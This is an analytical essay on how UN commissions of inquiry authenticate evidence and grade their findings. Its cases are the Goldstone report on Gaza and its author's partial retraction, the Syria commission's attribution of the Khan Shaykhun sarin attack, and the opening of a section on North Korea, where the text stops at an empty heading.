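Each check can catch something the others miss. In 2014 many people shared a video that appeared to show a boy rescuing a girl from sniper fire in Syria, but Norwegian film-makers had staged it in Malta. A staged scene may show no signs of later editing. Counsel, a British legal magazine, cites the video to show why investigators should examine an account's posting history.

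Genuine footage can mislead too. The UN commission on the 2018 Gaza protests found that Israeli officials had relied on a shortened interview with a Palestinian medic who had since died. The edit made her seem to be offering to shield Hamas, but the full recording showed that she had spoken of acting as a human shield for injured demonstrators.

UN reports rarely explain how investigators authenticated a video. A member of the Gaza protests commission said in an interview that at least three witness statements had supported the videos it used, about 95 per cent of which came from social media. Yet the commission's report said only that the commission had authenticated one of the videos, so readers could not judge how reliably it had done so.

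### Material that AI may have generated

Generative AI makes all of these checks less reliable. Rewald, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt*, point out that the "source" may be a program, that an invented scene can be internally consistent, and that sharpening a genuine image with AI can change important details. A long posting history used to suggest a real person because it was hard to fake, but a forger can now generate one with little effort. In terms of the village example, a convincing video or online account now multiplies the odds by less than it once did. Satellite images can also be faked, and the Berkeley Protocol's cover shows a deepfake of one.

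No settled standard yet exists for handling such material. Starling Lab's *Legal Experts Are Racing to Keep International Courts Ahead of AI* (2025) describes a July 2025 meeting in The Hague that drafted preliminary principles for courts and fact-finders. Rewald and colleagues, who include some of the meeting's organisers, suggest reviewing a file's origin before anyone watches it, because a vivid fake can influence people even after they learn it is fake. They also recommend cryptographic signatures that record changes to a file, though courts have not yet adequately tested these. A missing signature proves little, since many devices do not add one.

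The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar checks whether online material has been manipulated or staged, and lists AI-generated images and personas as an emerging risk. Its analysts compare several independent sources and establish where and when a recording was made. Shortages of staff and specialist tools have caused delays.

Investigators can also become too suspicious. Perpetrators may dismiss genuine footage as fake, and a commission that distrusts all digital material may demand so much corroboration that it leaves good evidence unused. The Ukraine commission's approach is probably the best protection against both errors. It identified victims shown in the drone videos, interviewed them and other witnesses, and collected death certificates and medical reports. Faking a video alone is much easier than also faking the injuries, hospital records and neighbours' accounts that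 would support it.

### Witnesses the accused cannot question

Commissions usually withhold witnesses' names, so an accused government cannot check whether a witness had a grudge, was elsewhere that day or previously gave a different account. In *UN Watch Legal Rebuttal*, Aizenberg objects more broadly to a UN commission's allegation that Israel deliberately targeted Palestinian children. Writing for UN Watch, which campaigns against what it regards as UN bias against Israel, he argues that findings on intent and criminal responsibility ordinarily need rigorous testing and corroboration before courts rely on them. He adds, however, that international courts have an established practice of using UN reports as evidence.

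Corroboration only partly answers the objection to relying on unnamed witnesses, because the accused still has to trust that the commission corroborated their accounts properly. Publishing names would often endanger witnesses or their families, but a commission can describe the kinds of evidence behind each finding and identify material that outsiders can check. The objection is strongest when a finding depends entirely on unnamed witnesses. It is weaker in Kherson, where much of the footage was public and Russia did not answer the commission's questions about the attacks.

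### From evidence to a published sentence

Once a commission has established the facts, it compares them with the legal definition of each violation. In Kherson, a single deliberate attack on a civilian was enough to establish a war crime. To determine whether there was a crime against humanity, the commission looked at the wider pattern. It documented attacks in Kherson city and 16 other localities, along more than 100 kilometres of riverbank and over more than ten months, and concluded that they were widespread and systematic and followed an organisational policy.

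The wording then tells readers how far the evidence went. No UN rule fixes the meaning of each phrase, but commissions generally use them as follows:

| Wording | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| "No doubt" | The evidence is well above the required standard |
| "The commission finds" or "concludes" | The evidence meets the standard |
| "Reasonable grounds to believe" | The evidence meets that standard, which the sentence names |
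| "May amount to" | The commission has not settled the legal classification |
| "According to official sources" | The information comes from someone else |
| "Received reports of" | An allegation has reached the commission, which has not made a finding on it |
| "Could not establish" or "unable to corroborate" | The evidence was insufficient, but the allegation may still be true |

In a report that uses the reasonable-grounds standard, "the commission finds" normally requires the same amount of evidence as "reasonable grounds to believe". A journalist who quotes the first phrase without mentioning the standard may make the finding sound more certain than it is.

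The summary of the Kherson paper contains several of these grades. The commission wrote that the footage "leaves no doubt" about the intent to target civilians, but cited official sources for the death toll of almost 150. It was "unable to corroborate" Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in the province because Russia did not cooperate, so the lack of corroboration does not clear Ukrainian forces.

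In May 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine wrote that the Russian attacks "may amount to" forcible transfer, the crime against humanity of driving people from their homes. For its next report, in October, the commission interviewed 226 people and geolocated 247 of the more than 500 videos it examined. It also traced the attacks along more than 300 kilometres of riverbank, according to the United Nations in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that the commission then concluded that Russian forces had committed forcible transfer.

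## The Goldstone report on Gaza and its author's reconsideration

Richard Goldstone, the South African judge who chaired the UN mission on the 2008–09 war in Gaza, came to doubt one of its gravest conclusions because of new information that emerged after its report. In April 2011 he wrote that Israel had apparently not targeted civilians as a matter of policy. His three colleagues on the mission stood by the report, and the UN had no procedure for resolving the disagreement.

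### The mandate and the investigation

Israel's offensive, Operation Cast Lead, lasted from 27 December 2008 to 18 January 2009. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the United Nations Fact-Finding Mission on the Gaza Conflict* (2009) cites counts by non-governmental organisations of 1,387 to 1,417 Palestinian deaths, and an Israeli count of 1,166. Thirteen Israelis died, three of them civilians.

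The Council called for an inquiry on 12 January, during the fighting. The original mandate covered only Israel's conduct, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Brookings reports that Goldstone refused to lead the mission unless he could also investigate Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza. The Council's president then gave the members wider terms in their letter of appointment, which told them to investigate "all violations" connected with the military operations, before, during or after them. The other members were Christine Chinkin, a law professor in London, Hina Jilani, a Pakistani advocate who had served on the Darfur commission, and Desmond Travers, a retired Irish colonel. The mission had about three months to do its work.

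Israel regarded the Council as biased and, despite the wider terms, refused to meet the mission's members, give them documents or let them into Israel or the West Bank. They entered Gaza through Egypt, and heard Israeli victims by telephone and at hearings in Geneva. Israel did not answer their written questions, but they received, through UN Watch, a paper setting out its position on the war.

The mission conducted 188 private interviews, investigated 36 incidents in Gaza and reviewed more than 10,000 pages of documents. It also broadcast 38 testimonies live from hearings in Gaza and Geneva, so that victims could speak directly to the public. Interviewees in Gaza were reluctant to discuss Palestinian armed groups. This weakened the evidence, because Israeli forces might have had a military reason for an attack if fighters had been nearby.

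The mission did not name a standard of proof. Its test, "sufficient information of a credible and reliable nature", did not specify how convinced the members had to be, so "sufficient" could mean anything from a serious possibility to near certainty. The members said only that they did not claim to meet the criminal standard. Goldstone, the mission's chair, told the American Jewish newspaper The Forward in October 2009 that in a court of law "there would have been nothing proven". Yet the mission wrote in the report's conclusions that it was in "no doubt" that responsibility lay first with those who planned and ordered the operations.

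### From the al-Samouni killings to a finding of intent

Goldstone later described the killing of members of the al-Samouni family as the most serious attack the report dealt with. Israeli troops reached the family's neighbourhood, south of Gaza City, at about four in the morning on 4 January. They ordered residents into the house of Wa'el al-Samouni, where around 100 people, mostly women and children, had gathered by noon. Early the next morning five men stepped outside for firewood. A projectile landed beside them, killing at least one. The survivors ran back in, and within about five minutes two or three more projectiles hit the house. One survivor, Saleh al-Samouni, said the attack killed 21 members of the family and injured 19.

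The evidence that the attack happened was strong. The mission visited the site and interviewed five family members and several neighbours. An ambulance driver described finding 15 bodies and two seriously injured children in the house on 7 January. The mission could not establish what kind of munition hit the house, but that did not affect the main finding. An Israeli army spokesman said on 9 January that the army had not targeted any building in or near the area on the day of the attack. Israel's military later investigated the strike, and the dispute shifted from whether the attack had happened to why it had happened.

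The evidence of intent was weaker. The mission had no order, radio log or testimony from anyone who had directed the fire. It reasoned from the circumstances:

- Soldiers had searched people and sent them to the house, so Israeli forces knew that about 100 civilians were there.
- The army controlled the neighbourhood and must have had the house under constant observation.
- There was no fighting nearby at the time. One report had a Palestinian fighter dying in the area, but more than a day earlier.
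- The first projectile landed close to the men soon after they came out, and the next ones hit the house after they went back in. The weapon was therefore accurate, and the men and the house were its intended targets.

The mission concluded that this was a direct, intentional attack on civilians. But an officer who mistook the five men for fighters and did not know who was inside the house could have ordered the same strikes, so the accuracy of the fire does little to show whether the killing was deliberate or a case of mistaken identity. The mission also treated "the Israeli forces" as a single actor, although the soldiers who sent the family to the house may not have been the people who ordered the strike. Those soldiers' knowledge is better evidence than the accuracy of the fire, since they should have reported where they had put 100 civilians, but the mission could not show that they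 had.

The mission could have made the more cautious finding that the al-Samouni attack was either deliberate or the result of a serious failure to check the target. When Israeli mortars hit a crowded street near a UN shelter, the mission called the choice of weapon reckless, which did not require showing that anyone wanted to kill civilians.

The report's finding of intent was stronger where the shooter could see the victim. Later that morning a soldier shot Iyad al-Samouni, a relative, in the legs as he walked towards Gaza City with other civilians. His hands were still bound with plastic cuffs soldiers had put on him. Soldiers then threatened or fired warning shots at relatives who tried to help him, and he bled to death.

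### From incidents to a policy

Besides its findings on individual attacks, the UN Human Rights Council's 2009 report described the whole offensive as "a deliberately disproportionate attack designed to punish, humiliate and terrorize a civilian population". The mission based this conclusion on the incidents it investigated, the destruction of homes, factories and water systems, statements by Israeli officials, and soldiers' accounts of their instructions.

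Some of this evidence pointed to wrongdoing other than a policy of killing people known to be civilians. One soldier quoted his battalion commander as saying, "If you are not sure – shoot." Such an instruction would predictably kill civilians, but the mission itself thought it was meant to reduce the risk to soldiers. The mission had also chosen its 36 incidents from a much larger number, so they could not show how common such violations were.

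The mission also inferred that the harm to civilians must have been deliberate, because Israel had planned the operations carefully and said it had made almost no mistakes. But governments have an interest in exaggerating their armies' competence, and the argument would weaken if one of the worst incidents turned out to be a mistake.

The critique excerpted in NGO Monitor's *The Goldstone Illusion* objected to the mission assessing Israel's strategic goals at all. This objection goes too far, because an investigator cannot examine responsibility for a pattern of attacks without asking what commanders were trying to achieve. But a finding about strategy requires evidence about the people who set it, and the mission had no access to Israel's internal planning documents or serving commanders.

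### What Goldstone withdrew

In *Reconsidering the Goldstone Report on Israel and war crimes*, published in the Washington Post on 1 April, Goldstone (2011) wrote that the report "would have been a different document" if he had known in 2009 what he had since learned. His main correction was that Israeli military investigations indicated that "civilians were not intentionally targeted as a matter of policy". He added that Israel's evidence would probably have influenced the mission's findings on intent and war crimes, but did not say which findings would have changed.

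He cited three pieces of later information:

- **The al-Samouni strike.** It was "apparently" the result of a commander misreading a drone image, and an officer was under investigation.
- **Israel's investigations.** A UN follow-up committee had reported that Israel devoted significant resources to investigating more than 400 allegations.
- **The death toll.** Israel's figures for how many of the dead were combatants had turned out to be similar to figures that Hamas had recently given, although he noted that Hamas might have reason to inflate them.

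Goldstone did not deny that the attacks had happened, and wrote that Israel's investigations had confirmed some incidents involving individual soldiers. He did not mention the findings on Israel's destruction of food and water supplies or its use of human shields. He also kept the findings against Hamas, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Hamas targeted Israeli citizens* pointed out. In an Associated Press interview carried by VINnews a few days later, he said that the report needed one correction, on Israel's intent, and that he saw no reason at that time to reconsider the rest.

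*Behind the Headlines*, from Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presented the article as Goldstone refuting his own report. Amnesty International USA's *Israel's Campaign to Avoid Accountability for War Crimes Must be Rejected* (2011) replied that he had rejected only the claim that Israel had a policy of targeting civilians and had not retracted the whole report. Amnesty was right that the retraction was limited, but it still mattered. Although the mission had not used Goldstone's exact words about policy, it had concluded that the offensive was an attack designed to terrorise civilians. His al-Samouni example also cast doubt on the mission's finding about that attack.

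### What the follow-up committee had reported

The committee that Goldstone cited had two members, the former New York judge Mary McGowan Davis and the Swedish judge Lennart Aspegren. Their final report, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Committee of independent experts*, came out in March 2011. The Council had asked them to assess whether the two sides' investigations were independent, genuine and effective. They did not reinvestigate the attacks and made no finding of their own on intent. Israel refused to cooperate with them too, so they relied largely on media reports and other secondary sources.

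Goldstone quoted the committee accurately on Israel's effort and acknowledged its concern that few inquiries had finished. But the committee's figures gave limited support for his conclusion. By its count, Israel had completed 19 investigations into the mission's allegations without finding a violation. Three others had led to disciplinary action, two had ended for different reasons, six were still open, and the status of six more was unclear. Israel had opened 52 criminal investigations across the whole operation, and three had led to prosecution and two to convictions. One soldier received seven and a half months in prison for stealing a credit card. Two others received three-month suspended sentences for making a boy search bags they suspected contained explosives.

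The committee could not establish the status of the al-Samouni investigation. According to press reports it cited, a senior officer had told investigators that nobody had warned him of civilians at the location. But soldiers from his unit had ordered some of them there, and air force officers had allegedly told him that civilians might be present. His explanation was plausible, but no court had tested it. Israel's military closed the case in 2012 without charging anyone.

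Israel's investigations also could not settle whether Israel had a policy of targeting civilians. The committee found no sign that Israel had investigated the people who planned and oversaw the operation. The head of Israel's military legal system had testified that his investigations were suited to individual incidents and were "not a mechanism for policy". A finding that the al-Samouni strike was a mistake would remove one piece of evidence for such a policy but would not rule it out.

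In another case, soldiers shot dead two teenage cousins, Matar and Muhammad Hekmat Abu Halima, who were taking wounded relatives to hospital by tractor. The mission said that the soldiers could not have been mistaken about who the cousins were. But Israel's military lawyers concluded that the soldiers had acted lawfully because they perceived a threat, despite discrepancies in the soldiers' own accounts. No one outside the army, including the committee, could examine the full evidence.

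### The co-authors' reply

Jilani, Chinkin and Travers answered on 14 April in a joint statement published in The Guardian, *Goldstone report* (2011). They wrote that "nothing of substance has appeared" that would change the report's findings about any party. They pointed out that most of Israel's 400 inquiries were operational reviews by personnel from the same chain of command, and that Israel had not investigated the operation's planners.

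Several outside commentators also criticized Goldstone's retraction. In *Where now for the Goldstone report?*, Dugard (2011) argued that Goldstone had disclosed no information that seriously challenged the report's findings. Dugard, a South African international lawyer, had led an Arab League inquiry into the same war, so he had his own findings to defend. Project Syndicate's *The Goldstone Reversal* called the retraction either unwarranted or premature.

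These critics were right that the available evidence did not disprove a policy. But the co-authors' statement did not mention the drone image, the most specific new fact in Goldstone's article. The claim that the image was misread was untested, but it was an alternative explanation that the mission had not ruled out. The co-authors could have defended the rest of the report while accepting that the al-Samouni finding was now less certain.

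### Where the mistake lay

Goldstone blamed Israel's lack of cooperation for the gap in the evidence. He wrote that the mission had found intent only where it had no evidence for "any other reasonable conclusion". Israel withheld information that the mission needed, so it was partly responsible for any resulting errors.

But cooperation might not have produced the drone explanation in time. According to the follow-up committee, Israel began its special command investigation of the al-Samouni killings ten months after they happened. The mission had published its report by then, and Israel opened the inquiry partly to assess the report's allegations. If Israel had cooperated in the summer of 2009, it might have just repeated its denial that the strike took place.

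The mission also knew it had not seen Israel's evidence, which was a reason for caution. Goldstone's test of "any other reasonable conclusion" was sound, but the mission did not apply it strictly enough to the al-Samouni strike. Mistaken identity was a reasonable possibility even before anyone reported the drone image, because armies often misidentify targets. The finding of intent therefore went beyond the evidence, though it may still have been true.

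Using the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" would not have corrected this reasoning, but it would at least have shown readers that the finding was provisional. Goldstone described the mission's work that way in 2009, when he told The Forward that he would not be embarrassed if later investigations disproved many of the allegations. The newspaper's editorial complained, fairly, that this modesty did not match the report's firm conclusions.

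### No procedure for revising a finding

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, asked the UN to "cancel" the report but did not explain what that would involve, according to The Forward's *In Op-Ed, Goldstone Retracts Key Findings on Israel's Intentions*. The co-authors answered that there was "no UN procedure or precedent" for reconsidering it. The mission had ended when it presented its report in September 2009, and the Human Rights Council and General Assembly had since endorsed the report. Neither Goldstone nor his colleagues had authority over the text any longer.

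Amnesty International UK compared Goldstone to a police investigator who changes his mind after completing a case file, which remains valid because a court will test its evidence. The comparison explains why one member cannot amend a report that four people agreed on. But no international court was about to test the report's evidence, so its findings remained in place without a trial or a review. Goldstone's doubts could not change the report's official status, but they were a reason for readers to look again at the evidence for intent.

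The General Assembly could have withdrawn its endorsement of the report, just as it revoked its resolution describing Zionism as a form of racism in 1991. But a vote among governments cannot establish what an officer knew when he ordered a strike.

Courts have rules for revising a judgment when new facts emerge. Under the ICJ's statute, a state can request revision if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew when the judgment was given, unless its ignorance was due to its own negligence. It must apply within six months of the discovery and ten years of the judgment. Israel would probably have failed this test, because its own army had the drone image all along.

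Applying the rule to commissions would give governments a reason to produce their evidence early, but it could leave a false finding in place because the accused government had behaved badly. Victims, prosecutors and the public also use a commission's report and have an interest in its accuracy, whatever the government did. The UN could instead let a small independent panel review a specific finding when significant new evidence appears and attach its opinion to the original report. A commission whose mandate continues can correct a finding in its next report, but the Gaza mission no longer existed when Goldstone reconsidered.

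## Syria: findings built up since 2011

The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria has been working for fifteen years, so unlike the Gaza mission, it can revisit its own findings. It has mostly strengthened them, but it also uses its conclusions about past attacks as part of its evidence about new ones, so an error in an earlier finding could carry over into later ones.

### From a three-month task to a standing commission

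The Human Rights Council created the commission on 22 August 2011, five months after the unrest in Syria began, and asked it to report by the end of November. The unrest became a civil war, and the Council kept renewing the mandate, which now runs until 31 March 2027, according to UN Geneva's *HRC CoI on Syria Press conference* (2026).

Al-Monitor reported in February 2012 that the commission had interviewed 369 people. The total reached 7,874 by the end of 2020 and about 11,000 by December 2024. By January 2021, the commission had produced 21 reports under its mandate and 12 longer papers, according to its ten-year review (UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, 2021). *Independent International Commission of Inquiry on the Syrian Arab Republic*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives a total of more than 30 reports between 2011 and 2025.

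Bashar al-Assad's government never let the commission's investigators work inside Syria, so they relied heavily on refugees. Paulo Pinheiro, the Brazilian political scientist who has chaired the commission since 2011, told The National (2024) that it gradually built a network of families and other informants inside the country. This must have made the commission less dependent on people who had fled, though the network probably included few serving soldiers or officials.

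Assad fell on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities gave the commission access that month. In January 2025 it published a report on detention and torture that drew on more than 2,000 testimonies, including those of over 550 torture survivors, according to UN Geneva (2025). Nearly all the work behind the report predated the access. By September 2026 the commission's staff had worked in Damascus, Aleppo, Homs, Raqqa, Suwayda and several other provinces. The UN's cash shortage limited what they could do in the second half of 2025, because it left them short of colleagues and travel money.

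In March 2026 the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria reported on the first fourteen months after Assad's fall, using more than 500 interviews. The new government had given the commission access, but the commission still criticized the government's forces, finding that they had made arbitrary arrests, often with violence. In Homs in January 2025, armed men ordered members of the Alawi minority, to which Assad belongs, to bark like dogs. The commission also described two waves of large-scale violence, against Alawis in March 2025 and against Druze and Bedouin communities in July. At least two consistent first-hand accounts supported each incident in the report, except where a survivor of torture or sexual violence was the only available witness. The new government answered the commission's questions, whereas Assad's government had not answered its questions about Khan Shaykhun.

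The latest update, in September 2026, dealt partly with Israel. The commission had identified 49 people, two of them children, whom Israeli forces had detained on Syrian territory and presumably taken across the border. Commissioner Fionnuala Ní Aoláin said this "may amount to war crimes" and promised factual and legal determinations in the spring. Asked where the detainees were, she said the commission had no information. She thought it was "probably" enforced disappearance, but said the commission had made no determination. Israel's mission in Geneva nevertheless accused the commission of holding an "Israel-bashing session", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN commission raises war crimes concerns over Israeli military activity in Syria*.

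### Carla Del Ponte's remarks on sarin

Carla Del Ponte, one of Ní Aoláin's predecessors on the commission and a former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal, was less careful when she discussed the nerve agent sarin on Swiss television on 5 May 2013. The commission's investigators had been interviewing victims and doctors in neighbouring countries. Swissinfo's *UN says rebels may have used nerve gas* reported her saying that there were "strong, concrete suspicions but not yet incontrovertible proof" of sarin use, judging by how doctors had treated the victims. DW also quoted her as saying, "According to the testimonies we have gathered, the rebels have used chemical weapons."

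The next day the commission announced that it had "no conclusive findings" on whether any party had used chemical weapons, as UN News' *Syria* (2013) reported.

Del Ponte had conflated the claim that a nerve agent was used with the claim about who used it. A patient's symptoms and treatment can indicate a nerve agent, but they are almost no help in identifying who released it. The phrase "not yet incontrovertible proof" was also misleading. The commission has never required incontrovertible proof, and the phrase suggested that the evidence had already met its ordinary standard and was approaching a much higher one.

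In June 2013 the commission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that limited amounts of chemical weapons had been used, but it needed more evidence to determine which agents were used and by whom, according to *UN says it's likely chemical weapons were used in Syria*. By March 2017 it had documented 25 chemical incidents and attributed 20 of them to government forces. Carla Del Ponte was still one of its three members when it published those figures.

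### The commission's case on Khan Shaykhun

On the day of the Khan Shaykhun attack, 4 April 2017, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria referred only to "reports suggesting that this was a chemical weapons attack" in *UN Syria Commission Condemns Khan Shikhoun Attack* (2017) and blamed nobody. It made its finding against Syrian forces four months later.

The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria began its reconstruction with reports from civilian spotters, who track military flights to warn residents of air strikes. At 6.26 a.m. the spotters reported two Sukhoi 22s taking off from Shayrat airbase, about 120 kilometres to the south. Witnesses saw a Sukhoi 22 over the town at about 6.45. It made two passes and dropped four bombs. Three exploded loudly, while the fourth made less noise and smoke, left a small hole in a road and released a gas that spread between 300 and 600 metres. Photographs from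 the hole showed a filler cap and a piece of bomb casing with green markings, both consistent with a Soviet-made chemical bomb.

The commission could not collect samples, so it relied for proof of sarin on a fact-finding mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. Mission staff attended the autopsies of three victims in a neighbouring country and obtained samples from ten patients in hospitals there. All three victims and seven of the patients had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance. Two patients had also given blood inside Syria, and DNA tests confirmed that the earlier samples were theirs, which tied the laboratory results to the town. Syria also handed over samples, which contained sarin too. OPCW (2017) therefore noted that nobody questioned the use of sarin or a similar substance.

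The commission worded its findings according to the strength of the evidence. It wrote that the tests and symptoms left "no doubt" about the release of sarin or a similar agent, but used "reasonable grounds to believe" for the claim that Syrian forces had dropped it.

The commission also addressed the claim that bombs had hit a rebel chemical depot. Residents denied that there was a depot, but the commission acknowledged that they might have said so out of fear of the armed groups or loyalty to them. So it looked for stronger reasons that did not depend on their honesty. An explosion would have burned most of the sarin or driven it into the rubble, and the sarin contained impurities that ruled out long-term storage in large amounts.

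### The Joint Investigative Mechanism's finding

The OPCW's mission had no mandate to assign blame. That task fell to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Security Council had created in 2015. In the Mechanism's *Seventh report* (October 2017), its three-member panel said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible for the sarin at Khan Shaykhun. The panel based this finding on "sufficient credible and reliable evidence", so the word "confident" alone does not establish that it applied a higher standard than "reasonable grounds", though it sounds firmer.

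The mechanism had the access that the commission lacked. Syria let its staff visit Damascus and Shayrat and showed them flight logs. They interviewed a Sukhoi 22 pilot, who said he had flown no closer to the town than seven to nine kilometres. A flight map showed an aircraft about five kilometres away. A weapons expert advised that a bomb could reach the town from those distances, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path. The mechanism acknowledged that it had no specific information confirming whether a Sukhoi 22 from Shayrat had attacked the town.

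Its case rested more on the crater and on chemistry. Forensic institutes and two explosives experts concluded that a heavy object travelling at high speed, probably an aerial bomb, had made the crater. A laboratory then studied samples of methylphosphonyl difluoride, a sarin ingredient, that the OPCW had kept from the declared stockpile Syria gave up in 2014. The impurities indicated that the Khan Shaykhun sarin was most likely made with material from that stockpile.

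The two bodies reached the same conclusion but differed on several details.

| Question | Commission | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A Syrian Sukhoi 22 over the town | A Syrian aircraft in the "immediate vicinity" |
| Height | Witnesses saw it flying low | One expert inferred a drop from about 4,000 to 10,000 metres |
| Chemical bomb | 250-kilogram class | 300 to 450 kilograms |
| Other explosions | Three conventional bombs, probably a small Soviet type | At least three buildings apparently hit by thermobaric or fuel-air bombs |
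| Main link to Syria | Only Syria flew the Sukhoi 22 | Crater, nearby aircraft and the source of the sarin |

The disagreement about height is the most problematic because the commission relied on witnesses who had recognised the aircraft. The plane may have flown at different heights on its two passes, or the expert's estimate may have been wrong, but neither report resolves the disagreement.

### How independent the two bodies' evidence was

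The two findings are barely independent of each other on whether sarin was present, because both bodies relied on the OPCW's samples and laboratory results. This overlap matters little here, since Syria's own samples also indicated sarin.

The evidence from the crater also overlapped. Neither body visited the town, and by the time the mechanism reported, someone had disturbed the crater and filled it with concrete. Both relied on photographs and videos taken by local people. The bomb fragments came from unidentified collectors who kept no record of their handling, and the mechanism acknowledged that this reduced the fragments' value as evidence. If somebody had planted the fragments, both bodies could have made the same mistake. The mechanism started from the OPCW mission's files and added 17 witnesses, some of whom may also have spoken to the commission, because both bodies needed survivors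 and rescuers from the same small town.

The evidence about who was responsible was more independent. The study of the sarin's ingredients, the flight logs and the forensic work on two videos did not depend on the commission's interviews. In the videos, an aircraft is audible as explosions hit the town between 6.42 and 6.52 a.m. Without the people who identified a Sukhoi 22, the commission would have had little to connect Syria with the bomb except its record of earlier attacks, but the mechanism would still have had a case. The mechanism's report therefore added a good deal of support on the question of responsibility, which was the point most in dispute.

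The mechanism pointed out that the chemical match shows where an ingredient came from, not who released the sarin. Rebels who had somehow obtained material from Syria's stockpile could have left the same traces. But the rebels had no aircraft, so the critics had to explain how the sarin could have come from the ground.

### The critics and the replies

In a report to the mechanism, Syria argued that someone had staged the attack by setting off an explosive charge of no more than ten kilograms beside a 25-litre container of sarin. It cited the shape of the crater and the absence of a bomb's tail or fins. The American physicist Theodore Postol had also argued in April 2017 that the sarin came from a device on the ground.

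The experts' reply on the crater was strong. A charge of that size would have done much more damage nearby, but a metal cabinet three to five metres away showed no significant impacts. The hole had no raised rim, and the casing was buried too deep for a surface explosion.

Syria also argued that sarin remained in the crater ten days later because a badly designed device had failed to disperse it. The mechanism answered that a bomb holding 150 to 250 litres, and leaving 10 to 15 per cent of it on the ground, would deposit more than a 25-litre device. This is less convincing. On those figures a bomb would deposit between:

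150 × 0.10 = 15 litres and 250 × 0.15 = 37.5 litres

The lower figure is less than the container held, so a device that failed to disperse most of its sarin could have left that amount behind. The residue is consistent with a bomb but does not rule out Syria's version.

In June 2017, the journalist Seymour Hersh proposed in the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that a conventional bomb had instead released chemicals stored in a building. His account is hard to reconcile with the traces of sarin in the victims' tissue. The Syrian government had said publicly that its air force bombed the town at around 11.30 a.m. or noon, but an air force representative later told the mechanism that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day. The "depot" in the public statements appears to have been a medical site where victims of the morning's attack were receiving treatment.

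The critics had one reasonable objection to the mechanism's work. It had medical records for 247 patients, and 57 of them gave admission times before the attack. Ten patients appeared to have reached a hospital 125 kilometres away by 7 a.m. The mechanism did not investigate these discrepancies and could not say whether they came from staging or from poor record-keeping in the chaos. It was probably right that they did not undermine its conclusion, since false records could not explain the sarin in the victims' bodies, but it should have asked the hospitals about them. In Human Rights Watch's *Syria*, the group's Ole Solvang said the report "should end the deception and false theories". It might have come closer to doing so if the mechanism had resolved the discrepancies.

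### What repetition can prove

Five days before the Khan Shaykhun attack, an unidentified warplane dropped two bombs near the village of Al-Latamneh, and at least 85 people fell ill. The commission could not identify the chemical. It blamed the Syrian air force because Syrian and Russian forces were bombing the area, nothing indicated that Russia had ever used chemical weapons in Syria, and the Syrian air force had used them repeatedly.

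This is a reasonable inference, but it makes each new finding depend partly on the old ones. If the earlier attributions shared a flaw, the Al-Latamneh finding would have the same flaw and would then make the next finding look stronger. In this case, later evidence supported the commission. The OPCW established within months that the chemical was sarin, and in 2020 an OPCW team with a new mandate to assign responsibility found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian Sukhoi 22 had dropped it.

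Repeated attacks are better evidence of intent than a single one. Air strikes hit a surgical and maternity hospital in Kafr Zeita on the afternoon of 28 April 2017, then at 2 a.m. and about 2 p.m. the next day. Three strikes within 22 hours are very hard to explain as accidents, and the commission had recorded attacks on medical facilities since the start of the war. It concluded that pro-government forces were deliberately targeting such facilities.

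The commission has also been able to revise its early findings over time. After attackers killed more than 100 people at Houla in May 2012, it reported in June that it could not determine who they were, though forces loyal to the government might have been responsible for many of the deaths. In August, after more interviews, it found that government forces and allied militiamen had carried out the killings. Its position on chemical weapons developed similarly after June 2013, as it first established what had happened and only later named those responsible.

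### The confidential lists of suspects

The commission has been compiling names since at least February 2012, when its first list included officials at the highest level of government. By 2014 the list covered people, military units, armed groups and airports used to launch barrel-bomb attacks, according to UN News' *‘Compassion does not suffice’ UN rights panel says* (2014). In 2015 Commissioner Vitit Muntarbhorn said there were four lists, which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights kept in a safe, The Jerusalem Post reported. Only the four commissioners had seen them, according to the Star Tribune.

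That year the commission came close to publishing suspects' names. It argued that continued secrecy would reinforce impunity, and Pinheiro thought that disclosure would put suspects on notice and might deter further crimes. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which documents crimes for future trials, replied that publication raised significant concerns for the justice process. VOA reported that Pinheiro also said releasing names "without any follow-up" would not be very constructive.

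The commission kept the suspects' names secret. By December 2024 it had about 4,000 names and had shared details with prosecutors in countries that were pursuing Syrian suspects, according to Al-Monitor (2024). This was better than publishing the names, because a prosecutor can test the evidence against a person and drop the case, but someone publicly named by the UN has no comparable way to clear their name. However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how reliable the lists are.

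Syria's courts have begun to try people from the old government. In August 2026 the commission stressed the importance of their rulings, Syria's state news agency reported (Attal, 2026, *UN CoI stresses importance of court rulings against deposed regime figures*). A month earlier, Syria had announced the arrest of Ahmad Habib Ali, a former colonel. *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports that he allegedly managed sarin stocks and supervised the production of about 20 chemical bombs for attacks in those years.

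Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that a detainee should face chemical weapons charges only if prosecutors can point to a particular attack and have evidence to support the case. The commission and the mechanism have documented the Khan Shaykhun attack in detail, but neither connected it to a named officer. Prosecutors would still need evidence such as a production record or a subordinate's testimony to link the colonel to the bomb used there.

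## North Korea: findings without entering the country

The UN commission of inquiry on North Korea never entered the country and had no network of informants there like the one the Syria commission built. It turned down offers of mobile phone contact with people inside the country because a call could have endangered them. In February 2014 it nevertheless found that the government had committed crimes against humanity and was still committing them. Eleven months later, its best-known witness admitted that he had changed important parts of his story.

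### Hearings in place of a visit

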